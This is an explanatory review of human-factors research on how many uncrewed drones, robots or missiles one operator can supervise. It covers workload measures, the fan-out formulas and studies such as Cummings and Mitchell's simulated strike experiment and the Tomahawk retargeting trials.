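# How many uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise

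## What it means to supervise several vehicles at once

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground robot, vessel or missile in flight with no person aboard. People direct it from elsewhere, and the number of vehicles one person is responsible for at the same time is called the vehicle-to-operator ratio, or span of control. Military drones have mostly had several people assigned to each vehicle. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reported in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that the Predator and the Shadow, two American drones then in heavy use, each had a crew of two. The Straits Times reported in *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026) that even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a pre-programmed path.

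If each drone needs six people, forty drones need 240, and this demand for staff is the main argument for having one person supervise several. A building inspection company has a similar problem if it must pay a pilot for every aircraft in the air. In its 2005 roadmap for uncrewed aircraft, the US Department of Defense called for research into the conditions under which a single pilot might control several at once. US civil rules still forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, a restriction that *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, connects to the attention that direct control demands. Some of the 240 people would still be needed even if each operator supervised several drones, because the aircraft would need as many mechanics as before.

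### Steering one, supervising four, commanding forty

An operator searching a town for survivors after an earthquake can steer a single drone by hand while watching its camera feed. Cummings and colleagues describe this work as three nested control loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable. The next is navigation, which covers routes, timing and no-fly zones. The outermost is the mission, which here means looking at rubble and deciding where to look next. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it, so she must attend to steering first and search with whatever attention remains. She checks the battery and radio link when she can.

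If the searcher flies one of her four drones by hand, the other three are unattended, so she gives each drone its own route and lets software fly it. This is called supervisory control. The person sets goals, watches and steps in, while software does the continuous steering. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists the supervisor's five roles as defined by the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The searcher plans four routes, enters them, watches four pictures, gets the drone that has stopped in front of a power line moving again, and keeps the routes farther from power lines on the next round.

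An operator's effort grows with every drone she adds. When robots work independently and each needs the same attention, her effort is proportional to their number *n*, which Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, write as O(*n*), a notation from computer science. If she has to coordinate the robots by hand, her effort rises faster than *n*. For example, if two drones must watch the front and back doors of a building at the same moment, a delay to either upsets the timing of both, and each correction creates the need for another. Sycara and Lewis expect this kind of control to be extremely difficult even with a few robots.

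With forty drones, the operator instead draws a line around the town on a map, and software divides the streets, routes and timing among the aircraft. This is called group-level autonomy. Some systems also offer ready-made group behaviors, or plays, such as surrounding a building. Giving the command takes the same effort for four drones as for forty, which Sycara and Lewis write as O(1). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on a system for directing offensive swarms, makes the same point in terms of interaction time, the time a person needs to bring one vehicle back to acceptable performance. One command to many robots divides that time among all of them, so each needs little, provided the operator can rely on the underlying automation.

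An operator who commands forty robots as one group gives up control over individual robots. If one of them keeps circling the same courtyard, a command to the whole group will not fix it. *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019) lists other problems that an operator cannot deal with through group commands alone: poor division of tasks, failures of individual robots, and errors that spread from one robot to the next. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) points out that as soon as she splits the group, or gives part of it separate orders, her effort climbs back toward O(*n*), in proportion to the number of robots, or faster. The effort of watching the robots may also grow even when the effort of commanding them does not. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, notes that group-level control can hold workload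 steady as numbers grow, but that following a partly autonomous swarm takes considerable mental resources.

Operators move among these kinds of control within minutes. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), pilots inspecting a simulated building watched the whole fleet until they noticed a problem, zoomed in on one drone to fly it by hand or change its route, then went back to watching. The software let them fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continued on their own.

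Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to keep the woman supervising the robots: she can recognize where the autonomy falls short, she may have information the robots lack, and she can pass on changes in the mission's goals. Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, add that automated planners allocate tasks and find paths faster than people do but can be brittle when something unforeseen happens. For example, she may be the only one who has heard about a gas leak in the east of the town, which would be a good reason to replan the search.

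### Approval and veto

Software that divides up the work also makes decisions, and a designer has to choose how the person responds to them. Under management by consent, the software proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves. Under management by exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. These are levels five and six, respectively, on the ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce.

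Management by consent and management by exception differ most when the person does nothing. Suppose the software proposes moving a drone from a half-searched street to look at a heat source elsewhere, and the searcher is too busy to respond. Under management by consent, the drone stays because no one has approved the move. Under management by exception, it leaves because no one has objected, and the street stays half-searched even though no person decided that it should.

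Management by consent may well be safer with four drones. Cummings and colleagues cite experiments by Ruff and colleagues in which people controlling up to four aircraft performed better and had better awareness when they approved each action. But the operator has to review every proposal, so with forty drones the proposals queue up and the drones wait. Cummings and colleagues warn that consent can overload the operator, and they cite other work in which management by exception improved performance in scheduling several aircraft.

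Under management by exception, the system acts unless the operator vetoes it, so silence counts as agreement. The US Army's Patriot air defense system worked this way during the Iraq war and gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues see these shootdowns as examples of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's recommendation without checking it. They also report that the displays were confusing and often incorrect and that training was poor, so the veto window was not the only problem.

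### Measuring the load on the person

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For the searcher, that means seeing that drone 12 has stopped, understanding that it has lost its GPS signal, and anticipating that no drone will cover the school unless she sends another.

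Utilization is the share of working time in which the operator is busy with a task. Suppose each drone needs 90 seconds of help once every ten minutes. Four drones then keep her busy for six minutes in ten, a utilization of 60 percent. Forty drones would need an hour of her help every ten minutes, so most of them would have to wait unless they needed help much less often. Sycara and Lewis treat the operator this way, as the server in a queue of robots that need attention. Even at 60 percent utilization, two drones can need her in the same minute. And if utilization is measured from a log of her mouse clicks, it leaves out the time she spent looking at a screen to work out what was wrong.

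The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and temporal demand, their effort and frustration, and their own performance. The questionnaire is cheap and well established, but Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, describe it as necessarily retrospective and unsuitable for adjusting a system while it runs. A single rating for a whole mission can also hide a brief period in which the person lost control.

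Researchers have therefore tried measuring the brain's electrical activity, variation in heart rate, and pupil size. These can be recorded continuously without asking the operator for an opinion. But light also changes pupil size, and fear or climbing stairs also affects the heart. Neither pupil size nor heart rate shows which drone caused the trouble.

Experimenters can also measure an operator's workload by giving her a secondary task, such as answering radio messages. They take slower or poorer answers as a sign that the main job has used up her capacity. However, the secondary task adds to her workload, and an operator who decides to ignore the radio will look busier than she is.

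None of these can substitute for measuring performance. In two online studies, Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms in which one drone vanished. The viewers had to name its color and rate their workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between clips, accuracy hardly changed, but the ratings depended on the direction of the change. After a decrease, people tended to report as much load as people who had seen no change, or more, as if the larger swarm were still affecting them. When the swarm changed by eight drones, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases, while the difference in ratings disappeared. The effects were modest, and spotting a vanished dot is very different from running a search. Still, a designer who looked only at the ratings would have missed the change in accuracy.

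Researchers measure operators' awareness separately from their workload. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the display and asks questions, such as how many drones have stopped and why. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique asks people to rate their own awareness instead, which is less disruptive, but someone who missed an event does not know that she missed it. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, used the self-rating together with the NASA index. Workload rose and fell with the demands of the situation, but touch signals, alone or added to the display, raised awareness without raising workload, so the two can change independently.

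### Three meanings of "can supervise"

A claim that one person can supervise forty drones may mean that the drones complete their mission, such as covering a town, in acceptable time. It may mean that the person is not overloaded and could keep up the work for a shift. Or it may mean that the person could notice a drone's wrong action and correct it before it does harm. A study can establish any one of these without establishing the others.

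The *FleetScape* experiment shows how they diverge. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in seven-minute sessions. The drones had 532 points to inspect on five buildings. Xu and colleagues reported coverage per drone, and the totals below are that figure multiplied by fleet size. Workload is the pilots' rating on the Bedford scale, a ten-point aviation scale on which a higher rating means less spare mental capacity. Awareness is the pilots' score on questions about the state of the drones, asked while the screen was frozen, with 1 as the best possible score.

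| Drones | Points covered per drone | Points covered in all | Workload | Awareness of drone status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.6 | 198 | 4.17 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 382 | 5.83 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 32.1 | 482 | 6.33 | 0.61 |

The pilots performed the task best with fifteen drones, but they reported a higher workload with each increase in fleet size, and their awareness of the drones' condition had already dropped at ten. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can handle five to ten drones while keeping their awareness, but ten seems a generous upper limit if safety is the concern. The study had six pilots, and they varied widely, so the exact figures deserve little weight. I would still expect a larger sample to show that the best fleet size for task performance is larger than the best for workload and awareness.

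Even the awareness score does not measure supervision in the third sense. A pilot who can say why a drone has stopped may still be unable to rescue it in time. To test that ability, an experimenter has to introduce wrong actions and count how many the pilot catches and corrects. The choice of errors also matters, because pilots with larger fleets shifted to attending mainly to what the system flagged. That works for a lost GPS signal, which triggers an alert, but not for a drone that inspects the wrong wall without detecting the mistake.

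One person supervised 100 robots in a field exercise under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but *GURU* notes that measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. A supervisor could also finish a mission with a low workload score and not know what one of the drones did during it.

### What a ratio leaves out

Cummings and colleagues compared nine sets of results, eight on uncrewed vehicles and one on air traffic control, and took from each the largest number that one person handled effectively, which ranged from one to twelve. The number varied mostly with the level of automation. In work by Dixon and colleagues, one person managed a single small drone without help in navigation, and two with an autopilot. The highest numbers came from missiles and other one-way weapons that navigated for themselves, leaving the operator only high-level decisions. All the results came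 from simulations, and in most cases an expert observer judged whether performance was acceptable, so the figures of twelve and two are not based on the same measure of success.

The task matters as much as the number of vehicles. In its project on one person supervising several aircraft, ASSURE (2021), a research center of the US Federal Aviation Administration, modeled and tested loosely coupled and tightly coupled tasks separately. Forty drones searching forty separate streets are much easier to supervise than forty that must move together. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) notes that mental load grows with the complexity of the environment as well as with the size of the swarm.

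The rate of unexpected events also matters. *FleetScape* made GPS errors more frequent as the fleet grew, which is realistic but means that its pilots faced more problems as well as more drones. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants watched drone missions and rated their workload on the NASA questionnaire. The median rating was 66 and 72.5 in the two calmer scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in the two where several events came at once and at least one drone failed to respond correctly. Because those two scenarios combined simultaneous events with drone failures, the ratings don't show how much each contributed.

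Hunt and colleagues call it impractical to define a universal swarm size that one person can manage, but a limit can be estimated for a specific task. This estimate, called fan-out, is based on how long each vehicle can work alone and how long each intervention takes. Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 drones for their own task. They treat it as an upper bound because radio delays, poor video and real danger would lengthen the interventions and shorten the time a drone could work alone.

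## Four simulated strike aircraft: calculating an operator's capacity

Fan-out, the estimate that gave Xu and colleagues their figure of 10.6 drones, goes back to Olsen and Goodrich's 2003 paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They wanted to compare robots by how many one person could attend to at once. The estimate needs only two measurements, interaction time and neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably on its own.

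### Fitting other drones into the time one can be left alone

Suppose a search drone can fly alone for 600 seconds before it needs help, and the help takes 60 seconds. While it is flying alone, the operator has time for ten interventions of 60 seconds each, so she can look after ten other drones. Together with the first, that makes eleven. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the formula this way:

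FO = NT / IT + 1

FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. The "+ 1" is the drone she started with.

Olsen and Goodrich calculate the same result from the share of her time that one drone takes up, which they call robot attention demand. Here it is 60 seconds out of every 660, or one eleventh, so she has enough time for eleven drones. If she steers a drone by hand, its neglect time is close to zero, so it takes nearly all her attention and the formula gives a capacity of about one.

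The figure of eleven depends on strong assumptions. The drones must be identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues define independence as meaning that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The drones must also need the operator at evenly spaced times, and she must respond immediately. With eleven drones she is busy for all 660 seconds of each cycle, but performance usually suffers above roughly 70 percent utilization. If two drones need her at once, one has to wait, and the formula doesn't account for that delay.

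For mixed fleets, Crandall and colleagues replace the single number with a test of whether a given team is feasible. Each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the operator to help all the others. Suppose she has three of the drones described above and adds an old one that can be left for only 90 seconds. Helping the other three takes 180 seconds, so the team fails the test, even though the average neglect time of the four drones would suggest a capacity of almost nine. The test exposes a problem that is not visible in the average, but it is stricter than necessary, since she could go back to the old drone after helping each of the others.

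Neglect time also depends on what performance counts as acceptable. An operator who tolerates a drone drifting 50 meters off its route can leave it alone longer than one who tolerates 10, so her calculated capacity is higher even with the same drone. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down has a similar effect, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator could then supervise more robots but search less of the town.

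### Adding the time that vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the missing term, wait time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time includes the time a vehicle spends in a queue while the operator is busy with another one, and the time before she notices that it needs help. Suppose each drone in the example waits 90 seconds, 30 of them in the queue and 60 because she has not noticed that it has stopped. Interaction and waiting then total 150 seconds. Dividing 600 by 150 and adding one gives a capacity of five drones, down from eleven without the waiting.

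Even after the operator turns to a drone, it waits while they work out what is wrong and what to do. Cummings and Mitchell count this delay as part of interaction time, so it also lowers capacity in the original formula. The delay may last a fraction of a second when the operator is steering by hand, but it can be much longer when they are giving a drone a new mission.

Software can shorten the queue by speeding up each intervention or spreading out the difficult moments, but this does little for a problem nobody has noticed. Cummings and Mitchell say such a problem may go unrecognized for seconds to minutes. They also say an operator can lose awareness when her workload is high, or when it is low and she becomes bored and complacent. Giving her less to do may therefore shorten the queue but lengthen the time before she notices a stopped drone.

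Adding wait time to interaction time is a little odd, because the operator is not working on the drone while it waits. In the example, she works on the drone for 60 of the 150 seconds. During its 30 seconds in the queue, she is helping another drone, and the formula already counts that work as the other drone's interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell justify the addition on the grounds that a waiting vehicle is performing below the acceptable level, so the wait in effect lengthens the intervention. That is reasonable, but it means the corrected fan-out reflects a penalty for slow service more than the number of interventions that fit into her time.

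Wait time also changes with fleet size. If the 90 seconds was measured while she supervised eleven drones, the queue would be shorter with five, and the formula would then give a capacity above five. Anyone using the correction therefore has to say how many vehicles the person was supervising when the waits were measured.

### Twelve people with four aircraft each

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulated attack on enemy air defenses. Each participant supervised four identical drones that flew themselves, with targets and routes planned before takeoff. The participant watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Threat areas could appear, move or grow during the mission, and each target had a time window for the attack. A simulated superior officer also sent questions by text as a secondary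 task.

The twelve participants, ten men and two women, had an average age of 26. Nine were active-duty officers or in officer training, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to pass a practice mission with no more than two replanning or targeting mistakes. Each then ran two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that called for replanning and one with thirteen.

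Cummings and Mitchell divided them into four groups of three, each with a different level of decision support:

- The manual version showed the schedule as a table of text, with a column for the next expected action.
- The passive version showed the same information as a colored timeline covering the next 15 minutes, so that a person could see when two aircraft would need her at once.
- The active version added advice. Software highlighted periods in which several aircraft would need the operator and recommended changes, such as moving the time of an attack.
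- The "superactive" version used the plain timeline, but software armed and fired the weapons whenever the rules of engagement allowed it. A box appeared 30 seconds before each action, and the operator could veto the action during that time. This is management by exception.

The simulation logged mouse clicks and when items appeared on the screen, and Cummings and Mitchell calculated the delays from that log.

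| Delay | What they counted | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting a troubled aircraft to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Queue | Waiting while the operator dealt with another aircraft, if she then went straight to the waiting one | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Unnoticed problem | An aircraft needed help while the operator did nothing about it and was not doing any other task | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

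Unnoticed problems accounted for most of the delay, 63 percent in the sessions with seven replanning events and 72 percent in those with thirteen. Typically, a participant forgot to arm and fire at a target, leaving the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. These delays varied widely, with a standard deviation almost as large as the mean.

The log recorded only clicks, so some of the 263.7 seconds may have been thinking time. A participant who spent 40 seconds deciding how to get round a new threat area would have looked as inactive as one who had not noticed it. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that they also could not measure how long people took to reorient themselves after switching between aircraft.

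For the sessions with thirteen events, they then calculated capacity with and without the waits for each level of decision support. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the level of support. These percentages compare estimates calculated from the behavior of people supervising four aircraft, and don't measure how many aircraft crashed or missed their targets.

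### When advice about workload adds to it

In the busy sessions, the aircraft of the group with a timeline and advice waited in the queue about as long as those of the group with a text table. Most people would probably expect the advice group to do better than the group that had the same timeline without advice.

Cummings and Mitchell found that participants with the advice had fixated on it. Whenever they had nothing specific to do, they worked on the periods of high workload that the software predicted, mainly by asking for changes to attack times. Moving an attack as the software recommended removed one conflict but sometimes created another for the participant to work on, because the aircraft would then reach its later targets at different times.

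Each request also took five seconds to get an answer, and the participant could not make another in the meantime. Approval was almost certain 15 minutes before a deadline and impossible just before it, so participants had good reason to deal with distant problems early. But while they improved the schedule, they lost track of what the aircraft were doing at that moment. Most of the queueing in this group's busy sessions came from a few long queues late in the sessions, when several difficult changes of plan were needed at once.

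Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these participants were not effectively controlling their four aircraft. Only the corrected formula reflected this. In a 2005 report for Boeing, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan similarly describe operators who became overwhelmed while optimizing the schedule for the immediate future.

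The evidence for fixation comes from three people. In the busy sessions, their queueing delay differed significantly from that of the veto group (p = 0.009) but not from that of the people with the plain timeline (p = 0.074), by Cummings and Mitchell's own threshold of 0.05. The mechanism is still plausible, because the tool rewarded people for attending to the schedule but not for watching the aircraft. A designer could test it easily by limiting how often the software offers advice, or by withholding advice whenever an aircraft needs help.

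### Thirty seconds to veto

The group with veto power had the smallest fall in predicted capacity, 36 percent. Arming and firing no longer required a command, so participants had to intervene less often and had fewer occasions to keep an aircraft waiting. In the busy sessions, their aircraft also spent less time with unnoticed problems than those of the group with advice (p = 0.046). These results support the case for management by exception when one person supervises several vehicles.

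A loss of more than a third is still large for a system that carries out its most time-critical actions by itself. The software handled arming and firing, but the participants still had to change routes, get aircraft to the right targets on time and decide whether each attack was appropriate. They also had to notice when a threat area appeared on an aircraft's route, and automating the attack did not help with that.

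The participants' slowness to notice problems also raises the question of whether the 30 seconds allowed for a veto is long enough to stop a wrong attack. Across all the groups, the mean delay for an unnoticed problem was almost nine times as long. The comparison is rough, because a box on the screen announced each attack, while participants had to discover many other problems themselves. But a participant who saw the box also had to know whether that aircraft should be firing at that target, which takes the awareness that participants often lacked. Cummings and Mitchell measured delays and did not report how many wrong attacks people vetoed, so the 36 percent does not show whether 30 seconds is enough. Later experiments on consent and veto, in which the automation makes mistakes, bear more directly on that question.

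### How much the experiment can support

With only three people at each level of decision support, one unusually good or poor participant could change a group's result considerably. Cummings and Mitchell say that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalize. The number of replanning events clearly affected both queueing and unnoticed problems, but the effect of decision support on unnoticed problems was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.144). The finding that busier sessions produce more waiting is therefore better supported than any ranking of the four designs.

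Every participant also supervised four aircraft. The experiment could show how well people managed four, but any estimate of capacity above or below four came from the formula. To test the formula, Cummings and Mitchell would have had to give people three, five or eight aircraft and see where performance fell.

The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, fitting a strike lasting hours into half an hour. This shortened the periods in which the aircraft could fly unattended, while the participants still thought and clicked at their normal speed. In a real mission, neglect time would be longer relative to interaction time, so the formula would give a higher capacity. But a real operator might watch for hours with little to do, and her attention could drift in ways that could not be observed in a busy half hour.

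Cummings and Mitchell call the corrected fan-out an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control. Mitchell and colleagues go further in the Boeing report, arguing that because losses of awareness are hard to eliminate, there must be a clear upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can supervise. The experiment supports the claim that these losses are hard to eliminate, since unnoticed problems dominated even with the best support. The conclusion about a clear limit holds for independent vehicles that each need a person from time to time. If a group of drones can sort out most of its problems without the operator, the limit depends on how often the group as a whole needs help.

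### Varying the number of robots

Crandall and Cummings, in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, did vary fleet size. Each of twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots through a maze that blew up after eight minutes. To collect an object, a robot had to reach it, wait while the person found a city on a map, and carry it out. The map task stood in for identifying something in video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the robots still in the maze at the end.

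The number of objects people collected rose with the number of robots up to six, then leveled off. But people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. Counting each lost robot as three objects instead of one would have made four robots look better relative to six.

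They then calculated fan-out separately from the data for each team size. A reliable formula would give four to six every time. The original formula's estimate rose with the number of robots the person had been supervising, and it reached the right range only with data from six or eight robots. An engineer who had tested the system with two robots would have concluded that people could handle far fewer than they could.

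The error came from neglect time, which depended partly on how busy the person was, although in the formula it is a fixed property of the robot. With two robots, people had time to spare and kept correcting the robots' paths, which ended each period of neglect early. With eight, they sent the robots to more distant goals and left them alone until they arrived. Interaction time differed by an average of only 2.34 seconds between the smallest and largest teams.

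The version with wait time gave fairly consistent answers across the four team sizes, which is a real improvement. But the answers were lower than the four to six robots that people managed best with, which is hard to reconcile with calling the corrected fan-out an upper limit. One likely reason is that the formula counts the time a robot spends waiting as the operator's working time, even when she is not working on that robot. In the maze, at least, the corrected formula gave a cautious estimate, and a designer who treated it as an upper limit could have lost useful capacity.

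Crandall and Cummings also estimated how often people attended to the robot that most needed them, and found that they did so less often with larger robot teams. Neither formula has a term for choosing the wrong robot. An operator may be busy for the whole session, and make every intervention short and competent, while a different robot needs her more.

### When the robots and the terrain change

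In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had already found neglect time difficult to measure. They first measured it without a user, by placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a random goal and timing how long it kept making progress. The results were consistently too high. On video, they saw users redirect robots heading for a dead end well before the robots got stuck. Users also gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones.

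They therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command, and divided it by interaction time. To measure fan-out, they gave people 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. Groups of eight people raced one another for prize money, because some earlier participants had collected their pay without trying very hard. Fan-out was much higher in the races, so some of the low earlier results reflected a lack of effort.

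All the robots had the same controls but dealt with obstacles differently. The figures are the average number of active robots.

| Robot's behavior at an obstacle | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and tries to continue | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

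Clearing some of the obstacles raised the planning robots' fan-out from about five to about nine, although the software and controls had not changed. The low-resolution screen, on which people had to scroll to see the whole maze, lowered it to about four. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise any of these figures for the same robot, but a buyer would learn little from them without knowing the terrain and screen used in the measurement.

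Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, since much of it consists of thinking. They calculated it from their equation and checked whether it was the same for all three types of robot, as it should be with identical controls. It was the same in the two tests on the normal screen. On the low-resolution screen, interaction time was noticeably longer for the robots that stopped at every obstacle. Fan-out was near one, and people spent most of their time entering commands and hardly any on planning. Another test varied the robots' speed. For the robots that bounced off obstacles, interaction time fell slightly as fan-out fell, which Olsen and Wood attribute to people having fewer robots to monitor and switch between. For the robots that stopped, it rose at the highest speed, when people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Olsen and Wood conclude that the equation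 describes many of the effects of supervising several robots but leaves out some relationships.

People can also coordinate robots that the model assumes are independent. When Crandall and colleagues tested predictions for teams of robots in difficult simulated worlds, some teams finished much faster than predicted. The participants had stationed robots in different regions and waited for goals to appear nearby. They ignored any robot whose region had no goals. This did not hurt their performance, because a robot that isn't needed can be left alone indefinitely, whatever its measured neglect time.

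### From a formula to a simulation

Later researchers kept the idea of measuring the demands on a person's time but tried to predict more than a single number. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007) added a model that relates the operator's performance to the cost and complexity of the mission. With this model, researchers can ask whether another drone is worth having. In the maze, that depended on the penalty for losing a robot. Fan-out alone is not enough to decide this, because it doesn't account for the value of what the vehicles achieve.

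Averages don't show that problems often come in clusters. Crandall and Cummings replaced the averages with a simulation of how a robot performs with and without attention, how people choose which robot to help next, and how long they take to choose. They ran the simulation thousands of times for each team size.

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, continued this approach by modeling how changes in the team or the design affect the whole system's performance. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, added the effect of the operator's workload to such a simulation. An overloaded operator may take longer over each intervention, which lengthens the queue and adds to the overload. At the US Naval Research Laboratory, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic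 Operator Overload*, adapted fan-out into a dynamic model for predicting workload during supervision. With a good prediction, a designer could have software take over some tasks before the operator falls behind, which a fixed limit on fleet size does not allow.

The simulation by Crandall and Cummings matched the general pattern of the results in the maze, but it predicted that people would collect slightly fewer objects and lose slightly more robots than they did. It was reasonably accurate for the team size used to collect the data and less accurate for sizes further from it. The predictions were especially poor when the data came from people with two robots, because those people chose and neglected their robots differently from people with eight. Crandall and Cummings suggest measuring people at several team sizes instead of one, although this would require larger studies.

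## Sixteen missiles in flight: when performance breaks down

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain did measure people at several fleet sizes, larger than those in the maze. They had 42 US Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them when urgent targets appeared. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The full study came out in 2007. The evidence is weaker than it looks for the two numbers often used to summarize it, 16 vehicles and 70 percent of the operator's time.

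### A job that did not exist before

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that ships can fire at targets more than 1,000 miles away. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) explains that nobody could redirect the earlier versions after launch. The newer Tactical Tomahawk can receive new coordinates in flight. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* points out that the upgrade required a system of human control where none had existed, so designers had no experienced users to learn from.

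The Navy has since put the missile into service, and the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, confirms in *Tactical Tomahawk Missile and Weapon System* that it can be sent to an alternate target during flight. A Navy test reported in Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015) was meant to show that controllers at several headquarters could redirect multiple missiles at once. But the report describes a single missile, launched from the destroyer USS Gridley, so it provides little evidence of how many one controller can handle.

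In the simulation, the controller had two screens. The right-hand one showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The left-hand one had a table called the decision matrix, which showed which missiles could be redirected now and what the later options were. When an urgent target appeared, the controller had to choose a missile for it, following the rules of engagement and orders from superiors.

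The left-hand screen also had a chat box, like those already in use on Navy ships. Some messages were routine reports from the missiles. Others were questions, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30, or which missile could reach a certain target soonest. Cummings measured workload by how long a participant took to answer, and situation awareness by whether the answers were correct.

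### Worse at sixteen, at either tempo

A chart in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, shows that overall performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. This was true both in sessions where new targets came every four minutes and in those where they came every two. The time people spent engaged in tasks also reached its ceiling only with 16 missiles.

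Twelve was therefore the largest fleet tested at which performance held up, and is probably the source of the upper figure in Cummings and Mitchell's range of one to twelve aircraft. But Cummings and Guerlain did not test 13, 14 or 15 missiles, so performance could have fallen sharply at 13 or slipped a little with each missile added. Cummings describes the decline as increasing with the number of missiles, which sounds more gradual.

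The chart shows 13 or 14 people at each combination of fleet size and tempo. With 42 participants, this suggests that each person supervised only one fleet size, at both tempos. Different people would then have supervised 12 and 16 missiles, and a few weak participants in the 16-missile group would have affected the comparison.

The evidence on situation awareness is less consistent. Cummings reports that the same chat questions showed no significant differences in awareness between workload levels, although the 2007 study found lower awareness with 16 missiles. Both findings may be true if "workload level" refers to tempo, as it does in the chart. Awareness would then have depended on how many missiles people had to track, not on how often targets appeared. Cummings suspects that the questions were not sensitive enough, or that answering them caused some people to lose awareness.

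More seriously, a repeat of the experiment did not find the same limit. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) gave 42 University of Virginia students 8, 12 or 16 missiles, some with the decision matrix and some without. The matrix helped, but the results "failed to verify previous missile loading estimates." With 42 people spread over three fleet sizes and two displays, the study could easily have missed a real difference between fleet sizes, and students may differ from Navy personnel in ways that matter here. Still, Guerlain worked on both studies, and the second was designed to validate the first. The limit of 12 to 16 missiles is therefore a single unconfirmed result, even for this task.

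### Seventeen aircraft in an air traffic sector

To support their finding, Cummings and Guerlain noted that in studies of air traffic control, controllers' performance had declined in a similar way when they managed 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan call the similarity remarkable and write that performance declines significantly beyond 16 aircraft.

Comparing 17 aircraft with 10 or 11 shows that performance was worse at 17, but not whether the decline began at 12 or at 17. The missile experiment has a similar gap between 12 and 16. If its largest fleet had been 20, the result might have been a limit of 20, and the match with air traffic control would have seemed much less striking. Both kinds of study do support the modest conclusion that people have trouble supervising when the number of vehicles is somewhere in the teens, even if they don't steer any of them.

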